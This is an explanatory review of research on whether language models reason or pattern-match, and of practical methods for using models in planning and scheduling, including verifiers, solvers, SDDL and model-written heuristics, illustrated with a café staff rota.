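The best-known statement of the sceptical view is *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* by Subbarao Kambhampati (2024), whose group built PlanBench. Kambhampati argued that language models perform "approximate retrieval". A database returns an exact copy of a stored record, but a language model rebuilds an answer word by word from the statistics of its training text. It can therefore blend many sources, and it may not exactly reproduce even a text it has seen. On this view, the same process produces both its creativity and its made-up facts.

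Kambhampati compares the problem to the interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" The first candidates had to work out an answer, but once the question was well known, a good answer showed only that the candidate had prepared. Language models are trained on much of the web, so a correct answer is weak evidence of reasoning. Renaming the objects and actions in a planning problem makes retrieval harder, and GPT-4's score fell sharply after this change. Valmeekam and colleagues found a smaller sign of the same weakness in an older model, Instruct-GPT-3. When they changed only the worked example in the prompt, it failed many problems it had previously solved.

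Approximate retrieval explains the 2023 results well. It also seems to predict that any language model will fail when the names are random, but Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 94% of its competition score with random names.

Defenders of the pattern-matching view could attribute newer models' success to training on more puzzles, but then no score could count against the view. A model that failed would be unable to plan, and one that learned to succeed would only have memorised. Kambhampati's essay takes this position, describing extra training as turning planning into retrieval from memory.

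### Multiplication and familiar steps

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed a testable version of this idea. To multiply 7 by 49, a person works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then adds the 6 to 7 × 4 = 28 to get 34, which gives 343. The team drew such calculations as graphs, with a point for each intermediate result and arrows to the results that depend on it. They suggested that a model succeeds when it has seen large enough pieces of the graph in training, without having learned the general rule.

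GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. To test whether a lack of practice explained the errors, researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. Neither training it on written-out steps nor training it for far longer, which cost $50,000 in one run, fixed this. The model's correct answers tended to involve steps common in its training data. On one size it had not practised, 82.3% of its correct answers followed at least one mistake in the written steps.

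This is good evidence that GPT-3 had not learned multiplication as a general procedure. The link between practice and success is weaker evidence, because a child who has drilled 7 × 9 will also do better on problems that contain it.

The paper also includes a proof that errors swamp long calculations. Suppose that each step has a chance ε of introducing a mistake and a chance *c* of accidentally putting an earlier one right. As the number of steps grows, the chance that the current result is correct falls towards a limit of at most

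*c* / (*c* + ε)

With ε at 1% and *c* at 0.01%, the limit is about 1%. The proof assumes that models recover from mistakes only by chance, which was reasonable for models that wrote one answer straight through, but reasoning models have learned to go back and check. If a model repaired an outstanding mistake at 20% of steps, the same formula would give a limit of about 95%.

Raju and Netrapalli later gave reasoning models from 2025 two of the same tasks, multiplication and a puzzle about picking numbers from a list, no two of them adjacent, to get the largest sum. The prompt for the puzzle spelled out the method, but accuracy fell smoothly as the lists grew, so not knowing the method can't explain those failures.

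### Likely and unlikely answers

Developers first train language models to predict text, so a model might do better when the right answer is likely text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* with tasks where likelihood should not matter. One task was decoding a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl", and decoding means counting back 13 places whatever the message is. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages that were likely sequences of words and 13% of unlikely ones.

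McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1-preview a year later and reported the results in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The model's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It did much better than GPT-4 overall, but the gap was no smaller.

Earlier models did far worse on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first, but o1-preview scored 99.9% on that version and 100% on the ordinary one. A gap reappeared on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order instead of alphabetical order. On some tasks, the model also used far more reasoning tokens for the rare version, even when its accuracy was the same.

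These results show that next-word training still affects a model that has also learned to reason at length, but they don't show that the model only matches patterns. A model that decoded each letter properly, with a few slips, and then favored sensible-looking sentences would produce the same gap, much as a person reading smudged handwriting guesses the likelier word. Both studies are out of date for the leading models, since o1-preview dates from September 2024.

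### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Arithmetic in base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8. To add 27 and 15, a person adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three ones. They write 3 and carry 1, and the answer is 43. The method is the same as in base 10, but far less text uses base 9.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, compared GPT-4 and three other models on 11 such pairs of tasks. They first checked that the models understood the altered rule. GPT-4 could name the next number in base 9 in 90% of cases, so misunderstanding the base explains little of its trouble. These are its scores for adding two-digit numbers when asked to reason step by step:

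| Base | No solved examples | 16 solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% |

In the left-hand column, GPT-4 did best by far in the base that dominates its training text, which fits the sceptics' account. The right-hand column fits that account less well. Sixteen examples cannot contain the answers to a thousand new sums, so GPT-4 must already have had most of the method and needed help to apply it.

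Examples don't always restore a model's accuracy so easily, and some drops were severe. When asked whether the opening moves of a chess game were legal, GPT-4 was right 87.8% of the time with the normal starting position and 53.6% with the knights and bishops swapped. Guessing would give 50%. Wu and colleagues concluded that a model can both reason and recite, in proportions that vary by task.

### People reason worse with misleading content too

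The premise that a reasoner would be unaffected by surface changes is true of a classical planner. It is false of people. Consider two arguments from Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*:

- Every student reads, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays.
- Every student reads, and some readers are professors, so some students are professors.

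The argument "All students are readers, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays" is invalid because the readers who write essays may include no students. Replacing "write essays" with "are professors" gives an invalid argument of the same form. People often accept the essay version but are much less likely to accept the professor version. In a 1983 experiment, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

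Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems and gave them to people and language models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. Both groups judged arguments more accurately when the logically correct answer matched common beliefs about the world, and they tended to make mistakes on the same problems. On Wason's card puzzle, the people who took longest did better, mainly on the realistic versions. Even professional mathematicians solve the abstract version less than half the time, according to earlier work the team cites.

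Most people are also less accurate on unfamiliar content, so a fall in accuracy there does not prove that a system isn't reasoning. A critic could fairly reply that people can reason abstractly when they have time and models cannot, but that argument depends on how models perform with extra time. Extra time helps some models a great deal. On *CRTBench*, high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's score on questions with a contrapositive from 72% to 95%.

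Models also vary much more than the comparison with people suggests. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and measured how much less accurate each model was when logic and belief conflicted than when they agreed. One of the conflicting cases was "All things with an engine need oil; cars need oil; therefore cars have engines", which is invalid although its conclusion is true. The average gap was about 11 points, but it was below 2 points in the best models and as high as 46.9 in a weaker one. The best models therefore showed very little of a bias that is strong in people, though the study did not test people on the same questions and so can't measure the difference.

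The human comparison does not excuse every failure. GPT-4 failed most Mystery Blocksworld problems even when it had a complete key to the disguise, which a person could have used to translate the problems.

### Failing a test and lacking an ability

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Wu and colleagues use this distinction to argue that people can adapt to new rules even if they do badly in a hurry. The distinction applies equally to models such as GPT-5.4, which solved almost no scheduling problems directly but about half when it could write code for a solver.

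A wrong answer can come from a missing method, a misread question or a slip by a model that has the right method. Asking the same question many times helps distinguish these causes, because a slip, unlike a missing method, should usually go away on a second attempt. Testing easier versions of the task also helps. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model that never solves six disks has a different problem from one that always solves five and sometimes solves eight.

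The phrase "pattern matching" makes the argument harder to judge, because writers use it in several senses that predict different results:

| Possible meaning | What it predicts | How it fits the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating stored answers | Failure on every new problem | Badly, since models have written valid plans of more than 500 actions for newly generated tasks |
| Filling in familiar templates | Success near familiar problems, failure on new structures and greater lengths | Well for GPT-3 on multiplication, and poorly for Gemini 3.1 Pro on puzzles that it did not recognise under random names |
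| Any process learned from the statistics of text | Nothing in particular | It fits every possible result |

Only the template version of the pattern-matching claim is both testable and still plausible for some models. The broadest version may be true, but it would not show that a model isn't reasoning, because a process learned from text could still be reasoning.

### Whether the written working is the reasoning

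Since reasoning models appeared, critics have put more weight on a different argument, that the text a model writes before answering is not a record of how it reached the answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, though they accept that writing more text before answering makes models more accurate. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so the steps don't have to be sound. DeepSeek's researchers had pointed to an "aha" in R1's working as a sign of sudden insight, but the training data contains many examples of people writing "aha", and the model may be copying them.

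The main evidence comes from an experiment with mazes. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 squares. Some learned from mazes with only the solutions. Others also saw the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, as the working before each solution. A third group saw steps copied from a different maze, so the working had nothing to do with the problem. On 1,000 new mazes of the same type, the models found a valid path this often:

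- Solutions only: 10.0%
- Correct working: 79.9%
- Working from another maze: 83.3%

The working clearly helped, but its content hardly mattered. On a second type of maze, models trained on irrelevant working scored 89.1%, against 56.2% for those trained on correct working. But accuracy fell slightly when Valmeekam and colleagues mixed correct and irrelevant working in the training data, and they suspect that the benefit comes from a consistent format.

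This is strong evidence against reading a model's working as a faithful account of its calculation, but weak evidence against reasoning. The model with irrelevant working still found correct paths through mazes it had never seen, so it must have been computing them in a way its working didn't show. The models were also small and trained to imitate a fixed format, whereas large reasoning models develop much of their working through trial and error. Even in this experiment, when the mazes were like those in training, 97.7% of the correct answers from the model with proper working came with fully valid steps. On much harder mazes, about half did.

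The more immediate risk is that a model's working will mislead users. In a study that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, seeing the working, or a summary of it, made participants more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was right.

### Evidence from inside models

Examining a model's internal calculations is a more direct way to find out what it does. Researchers usually begin with a probe, a simple program that tries to read a piece of information from the model's internal state. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the internal state and see whether the output changes to match.

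The best-known example is a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. A probe could still read the position of the pieces from the model's internal state, and when the researchers altered that stored position, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. The model was therefore keeping track of an intermediate state, as a planner also has to do.

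Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported similar results for a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in 2025. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated an internal representation of "Texas" before answering "Austin". When the team replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also planned ahead when it wrote rhyming verse, though only by a few words. Candidates for the last word of a line were active before it began the line, and when the team blocked one of them, the model wrote a line with a different ending.

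Other findings support the sceptics. Raju and Netrapalli cite Nikankin and colleagues (2024), who found that models did arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than a general algorithm. Poddar and colleagues describe a study that traced how models process syllogisms, in which beliefs about the world interfered with the inference mechanism. The same network can evidently contain both a mechanism for logical inference and a bias that disrupts it.

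These studies can refute the claim that a model never represents intermediate steps or looks ahead, because one clear example is enough. They can't show how often it does so, because researchers choose examples simple enough to trace, and a model may not use the method it uses to complete one sentence when it writes a plan of 500 actions.

### Computer-checked proofs

In 2026, AI systems began to settle well-known open problems in mathematics. A proof is a good test of reasoning because each step has to follow from what came before. Programs such as Lean can check a proof, and they accept it only if every step obeys the rules of logic. The AI systems also could not have retrieved finished answers to these problems, because nobody had any.

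The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, one such case, concerns how many pieces of its input a computer must read to answer a yes-or-no question. Its proof implies that on most random inputs, quantum computers can't use exponentially fewer reads than ordinary ones. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) reported that a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) reported that Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had worked through it.

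This refutes the strong claim that systems built on language models cannot carry out a long chain of valid inference. It is much weaker evidence about a model answering alone, because a system built on a model can try many routes and discard the ones that fail. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and the model proposes a correct next step one time in ten. With one attempt at each step, its chance of completing the proof is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If a checker immediately rejects every bad step, the system needs only about 10,000 proposals. The model still has to propose the right step far more often than chance, because the checker doesn't suggest any steps, but a modest success rate is enough.

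The search behind OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem took about 10,000 agents and 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The case is therefore better evidence that AI can carry out an argument than that it thought of the approach.

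Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a general-purpose OpenAI model that solved a famous open problem in one shot in May. Its writer, John Pavlus, still thinks the scientific interpretation of what these systems do is unsettled.

### Process, generality and reliability

Much of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one: whether the model's process is reasoning, how wide a range of problems it works on, and how often it succeeds.

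Whether the process is reasoning depends partly on the definition. Quanta Magazine defines reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. A checked proof meets that standard, but the maze experiment shows that a model can reach a correct answer by steps other than the ones it writes. Kambhampati sets a stricter standard, requiring that the solver can establish from first principles that its guess is right. Benchmarks that score only final answers cannot decide between these definitions or show which steps produced an answer. Studies of a model's internals can give partial evidence about those steps, as can experiments that alter the written steps and check whether the answer changes.

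Benchmarks can measure how general an ability is if their tasks differ from familiar ones in a controlled way, by name, rule, structure or length. The results may not extend to kinds of change that the researchers didn't test. For example, misleading names did not affect Gemini 3 Flash's performance in Blocksworld, but it might still do badly at chess if the knights and bishops swapped starting positions.

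Benchmarks are best at measuring reliability, which a famous proof tells us almost nothing about. The proof is a single success, reported without a count of the problems on which the same system ran for three days and found nothing.

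## Using language models for planning and scheduling in practice

A language model that often makes mistakes can still help produce a reliable plan if something else catches the mistakes. The four main ways to use a model for planning are to have it write the plan itself, propose plans for a verifier to accept or reject, translate the request for a solver, and write a program that does the planning.

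### One rota, four ways

Suppose a café manager has three staff, Ana, Ben and Cara, and writes: "Rota for Friday to Sunday please. One person opens and one closes each day. Two shifts each, on different days. Ben is away on Saturday, Cara can't do evenings, and no clopens." A clopen means closing one night and opening the next morning.

Three people can fill six shifts in 3⁶ = 729 ways, but only three of these rotas meet every requirement. Ana has to close on Saturday, because Ben is away and Cara can't work evenings. Cara therefore opens that day, and Ana can't open on Sunday. One of the valid rotas differs from a faulty one only on Sunday:

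| Shift | Faulty rota | Valid rota |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, open | Cara | Cara |
| Friday, close | Ben | Ben |
| Saturday, open | Cara | Cara |
| Saturday, close | Ana | Ana |
| Sunday, open | **Ana** | **Ben** |
| Sunday, close | **Ben** | **Ana** |

If the model writes the rota itself, the manager gets six names with no assurance that the rota follows the rules. The faulty rota breaks only the rule about clopens (a closing shift followed by an opening shift the next morning), and that violation is easy to miss at a glance.

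If a verifier checks the rota, it reports that Ana closes on Saturday and opens on Sunday. Given this message, the model swaps the Sunday shifts, and the new rota passes the check.

To use a solver, the model turns the request into constraints. Let *x*(*p*, *s*) be 1 if person *p* works shift *s* and 0 otherwise. "One person opens and one closes" means that the sum of *x*(*p*, *s*) over the three people is 1 for every shift. The ban on clopens becomes

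*x*(*p*, Saturday close) + *x*(*p*, Sunday open) ≤ 1

for each person, with a matching line for Friday night. The solver then does the search. If Ana falls ill on Saturday, it can also prove that no rota works, whereas a model and a verifier would go back and forth until they hit a limit.

The model can write a program that reads the names, absences and rules and tries all 729 combinations. The manager can run it again next week without the model.

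### Proposals and a verifier

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam et al., 2024) proposes pairing a model with outside checkers, called critics. The model suggests a plan, the critics test it, and a controller combines their objections into a new prompt. If the critics are sound, no faulty plan gets through. The system can still fail to find a plan, because it depends on the model to suggest a good one.

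Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the idea on TravelPlanner and the three Natural Plan tasks, allowing up to ten rounds:

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trips | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
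| Meetings | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

Ten independent attempts with an average success rate of 3.4% would solve at most about 30% of the trips. GPT-4o solved 40%, so the feedback must have helped. For TravelPlanner, the same calculation gives a maximum of 58%, far above the 23.9% that GPT-4o reached, probably because the model had almost no chance on many of the requests. Critics helped little on the largest trips, with GPT-4o solving none of the 200 ten-city trips alone and six with critics.

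The critics in this study were the benchmarks' own marking programs, which a café manager would not have. But the team found that GPT-4 Turbo could write equivalent critics that needed only minor corrections.

A critic also guarantees only what it checks. In the meeting task, the goal is to see as many friends as possible, but apart from the format check, the only critic checked for conflicts in time and place. A plan to see one friend could therefore pass even when there was time to see four.

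### Whether a model can check its own plans

Having the model check its own answers would save the work of writing a verifier. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this with GPT-4 in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, using three tasks: stacking blocks, combining four numbers to make 24, and colouring a network so that linked points have different colours. GPT-4 proposed an answer, judged it and tried again if it found a fault. The results were almost always worse than with a single attempt, because GPT-4 often rejected correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones.

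GPT-4's scores rose substantially when a reliable program judged its answers. Most of the gain remained even when the program gave no feedback and the team just repeated the original question until an answer passed, so the program helped mainly by determining when to stop asking.

Google DeepMind researchers later got a much better result from self-checking. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reports that it raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on PlanBench's plain Blocksworld problems from 49.8% to 89.3%. The prompt gave the model the rules and told it to go through the plan one action at a time, checking each condition and writing down the new state. The researchers used the verifier VAL only to score the final plans. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68% to 89.5%, but Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve on Blocksworld.

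A little algebra shows how good a check has to be. Suppose that each proposed plan is right with probability *p*, and that the check passes right plans with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*. If the model keeps trying until a plan passes, and the attempts are independent, the chance that the accepted plan is right is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

With a perfect verifier, *b* is 0 and the result is 100%. If *a* equals *b*, the check doesn't help and the result is *p*. Raising the result from 50% to 89% requires a check that passes correct plans about eight times as often as wrong ones.

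The two studies used different models and different prompts, so the step-by-step method may not explain the whole difference. Bohnet's team also found that a majority vote among five checks did nearly as well on Blocksworld as a perfect verifier. Their results are good evidence that models from late 2024 could check a plan when the prompt stated every rule.

They are weaker evidence about requests like the café manager's. A model that doesn't know what a clopen is will probably misread the word again when it checks the rota, and the same mistake will recur across five votes.

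### Translation for a planner or solver

La Malfa and colleagues built a system in which a language model summarises the request in a structured form and then writes it in PDDL. A classical planner looks for a plan, and any error messages go back to the model, which can revise the PDDL up to four times. Finally, the model puts the plan into English.

With this system, GPT-5.4's PlanBench scores rose from 33.3% to 100% on Mystery Blocksworld, from 7.3% to 100% on the disguised delivery problems, and from 21.3% to 90% on Depots. Gemini 3 Flash was already close to 100% on all of these, and its scores changed by less than a percentage point on every task. The system therefore helps most when the model can describe a problem properly but can't solve it at the settings used.

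GPT-5.4 did not improve overall on Natural Plan. Its score rose 2 points on calendar scheduling but fell 4 on meeting planning and 2 on trip planning, differences that could all be scoring noise. Its very low trip scores are probably due to the way it counts travel days, which a planner can't correct.

Translating a problem into PDDL for a planner can also lower accuracy. On Sokoban puzzles with corridors of 90 to 100 squares, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 78% alone to 20% with the planner. La Malfa and colleagues don't explain the drop, but the model has to write out every square of a long corridor in PDDL and may get some wrong.

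Scheduling needs a different kind of solver, and the usual way to reach one is for the model to write code for it. The code has to define every variable and limit, none of which appears in the original request. Sharma and Sharma, in their follow-up to *SCHEDBench*, designed a much smaller language called SDDL (Scheduling Domain Definition Language), which has only seven kinds of statement. Part of the print-shop problem would look like this:

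```
task("print posters", machine="printer", duration=3)
task("cut posters", machine="cutter", duration=2)
before("print posters", "cut posters")
no_overlap("printer")
```

An ordinary program, the compiler, turns these statements into solver code in the same way every time. The table shows how often each method gave a feasible schedule for 300 job shops and projects. The researchers tested SDDL only with smaller models:

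| Model | Writes the schedule | Writes solver code | Writes SDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% | 21.7% | 55.3% |
| Devstral Small 2 (24B) | 1.3% | 7.0% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7% | 56.7% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 53.3% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.0% | 12.0% | – |

With SDDL, a 27-billion-parameter model did about as well as GPT-5.5. Among the other models, solver code greatly improved Claude Opus 4.6's results, but Gemini 3 Flash did worse with it, and about three-quarters of its solver-code runs failed outright.

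The solver's biggest advantage was the quality of its schedules. At least half of the feasible schedules from SDDL matched the best known solution, whereas GPT-5.5's own feasible schedules typically took 37% longer than the best.

### Programs that models write

A model can also write just the part of a planner that needs insight, the heuristic, which estimates how far a state is from the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp asked models to write heuristics in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (NeurIPS, 2025). DeepSeek R1's heuristic for Blocksworld adds 1 for each misplaced block and 2 for every block on top of it, so a misplaced block under three others adds 7.

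A bad heuristic estimate can slow the search but can't produce an invalid plan, because the planner still applies only legal actions and stops only at the goal.

For each of eight types of puzzle, the team asked a model for 25 heuristics, tried them all on training tasks and kept the best. They then ran an unoptimised Python planner on 720 mostly much larger tasks:

| Source of the heuristic | Tasks solved (of 720) |
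|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 373 |
| Best existing method that learns from training tasks (fast C++ planner) | 371 |
| Best general-purpose heuristic tested (fast C++ planner) | 324 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 296 |
| Standard general-purpose heuristic (same Python planner) | 243 |
| Small model distilled from R1 | 214 |

All the experiments cost about $7 because the model is needed only once per type of puzzle, not for each task. R1's heuristics were not better on every type of puzzle. On Floortile, they solved 4 of 90 tasks, while the standard heuristic solved 10.

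These tasks came with correct PDDL descriptions, which most people don't have. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies the same idea to problems that are hard to state in PDDL, by describing them in the programming language Rust instead. An error in such a description could produce a plan that works in the program but not in reality.

### A guarantee for the wrong problem

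A solver guarantees that its answer is correct only for the problem it is given. If the model doesn't recognise the word "clopen" and leaves that rule out, the faulty rota in the table satisfies the remaining constraints, as do the three valid ones. If the solver returns the faulty one, it will correctly report that every constraint it was given is met, and the manager will have more reason to trust the rota than if the model had made it up.

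Sharma and Sharma's results suggest that such errors are common on large problems. GPT-5.5's solver code ran on 95% of problems but gave feasible schedules for only 53.3%. On the other 42% or so, the code ran but produced either no schedule or one that broke a rule of the original problem. The researchers could identify the invalid schedules because they checked every schedule against the original problem in formal notation, but the café manager has only the message to check against.

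One defence is to test the translation on cases with known answers. The manager could enter last month's rota, which had Ana close one night and open the next morning, and see whether the constraints reject it. It also helps to have the model list the constraints in plain words, since a missing constraint is easier to notice in a short list than in a page of code. Neither method would catch a requirement that the manager forgot to mention, such as keeping Ben and Cara apart at the handover because they have fallen out.

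### Everyday tasks with scattered requirements

Plans can look complete but be unusable. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a 2023 news story by Kugel and Hiltner about travel guidebooks that were made mostly from language-model output and disappointed buyers who had mistaken them for usable plans.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models leave such gaps in everyday errands. Its 100 tasks are based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. A typical task comes with 188 files, including emails, calendars and saved web pages, some of them out of date. A model passes only if it meets every requirement, including safety requirements such as not revealing private details. Between 7 November and 2 December 2026, the team ran 19 models in five harnesses, the programs through which a model reads files and takes actions.

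The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of attempts and passed all three attempts on 48.8% of tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% of attempts, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% at about a sixth of GPT-6 Astra's cost. These scores are averages over three effort settings. At its highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 66.4%.

Several of the most common failures were planning failures. These figures cover all the models:

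- In a task that involved a work call, 76% of attempts didn't make sure that someone would collect a child from school at the right time.
- In planning a trip to Oxford, 39% either failed to reject a saved train page from an earlier journey or kept a non-refundable seat at the expense of a pickup.
- In a reply to a clinic, 19% offered an appointment time that clashed with work or family commitments.

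All of this happened in simulations, and an answer could fail the first two requirements just by not mentioning the issue. But someone who delegates the arrangements would want to be told about the school pickup, and the models had access to the files.

The overall scores somewhat understate the models' ability. In one task, an assistant had to choose a restaurant from conflicting records. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Most of the rest failed because they didn't name the files behind the decision, which the request had asked for. Without that requirement, about 87% would have passed. A language model did most of the marking. When people reviewed a sample of its decisions, they disagreed with 16 of 80 fails and 12 of 198 passes.

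### When a model's own plan is good enough

Whether to check a plan depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the plan has a serious fault, *C* the cost of acting on it, *d* the share of faults that a check would find, and *k* the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *C* > *k*

If one in ten café rotas written by a model has a fault, each fault costs £150 in overtime and goodwill, and a careful read catches 90% of faults, then a two-minute check saves an average of £13.50 per rota. The model's first answer is good enough for choosing the order in which to visit three museums, because a mistake there matters little.

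Plan size affects nearly every term. On the four-week nurse rosters in *SCHEDBench*, GPT-5.5 met all the mandatory rules on 97% of the easy problems, 67% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Bigger plans are also harder for people to check, so *d* falls as *p* rises. A program checks a thousand shifts as thoroughly as six, and each reuse spreads the work of setting it up over more plans.

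A solver is also useful when the plan has to be the best one possible. A person or a verifier can confirm that a schedule breaks no rules, but neither can easily tell whether a faster one exists. A solver can often prove that no faster schedule is possible.

| Task | Reasonable approach |
|---|---|
| Weekend outing, where mistakes are cheap | Use the model's plan as it is |
| Small rota with a few written rules | Let the model write it, then check it against each rule |
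| Similar rota every week | Have the model write a program or verifier, and test it on old rotas |
| Factory schedule or large project, where delay is expensive | Translate it for a solver, and have someone who knows the work check the constraints |
| Travel for someone with medical or access needs | Use the model for ideas, and confirm each booking with the provider |

The hardest case is a plan that nobody involved can check. Kambhampati points out that repeatedly prompting a model until its answer looks right is of doubtful value when the person prompting can't tell whether the answer is right. A manager who has never run a ward can't tell whether a model's nurse roster is safe by reading it carefully, and should have someone who knows the rules check it before using it.
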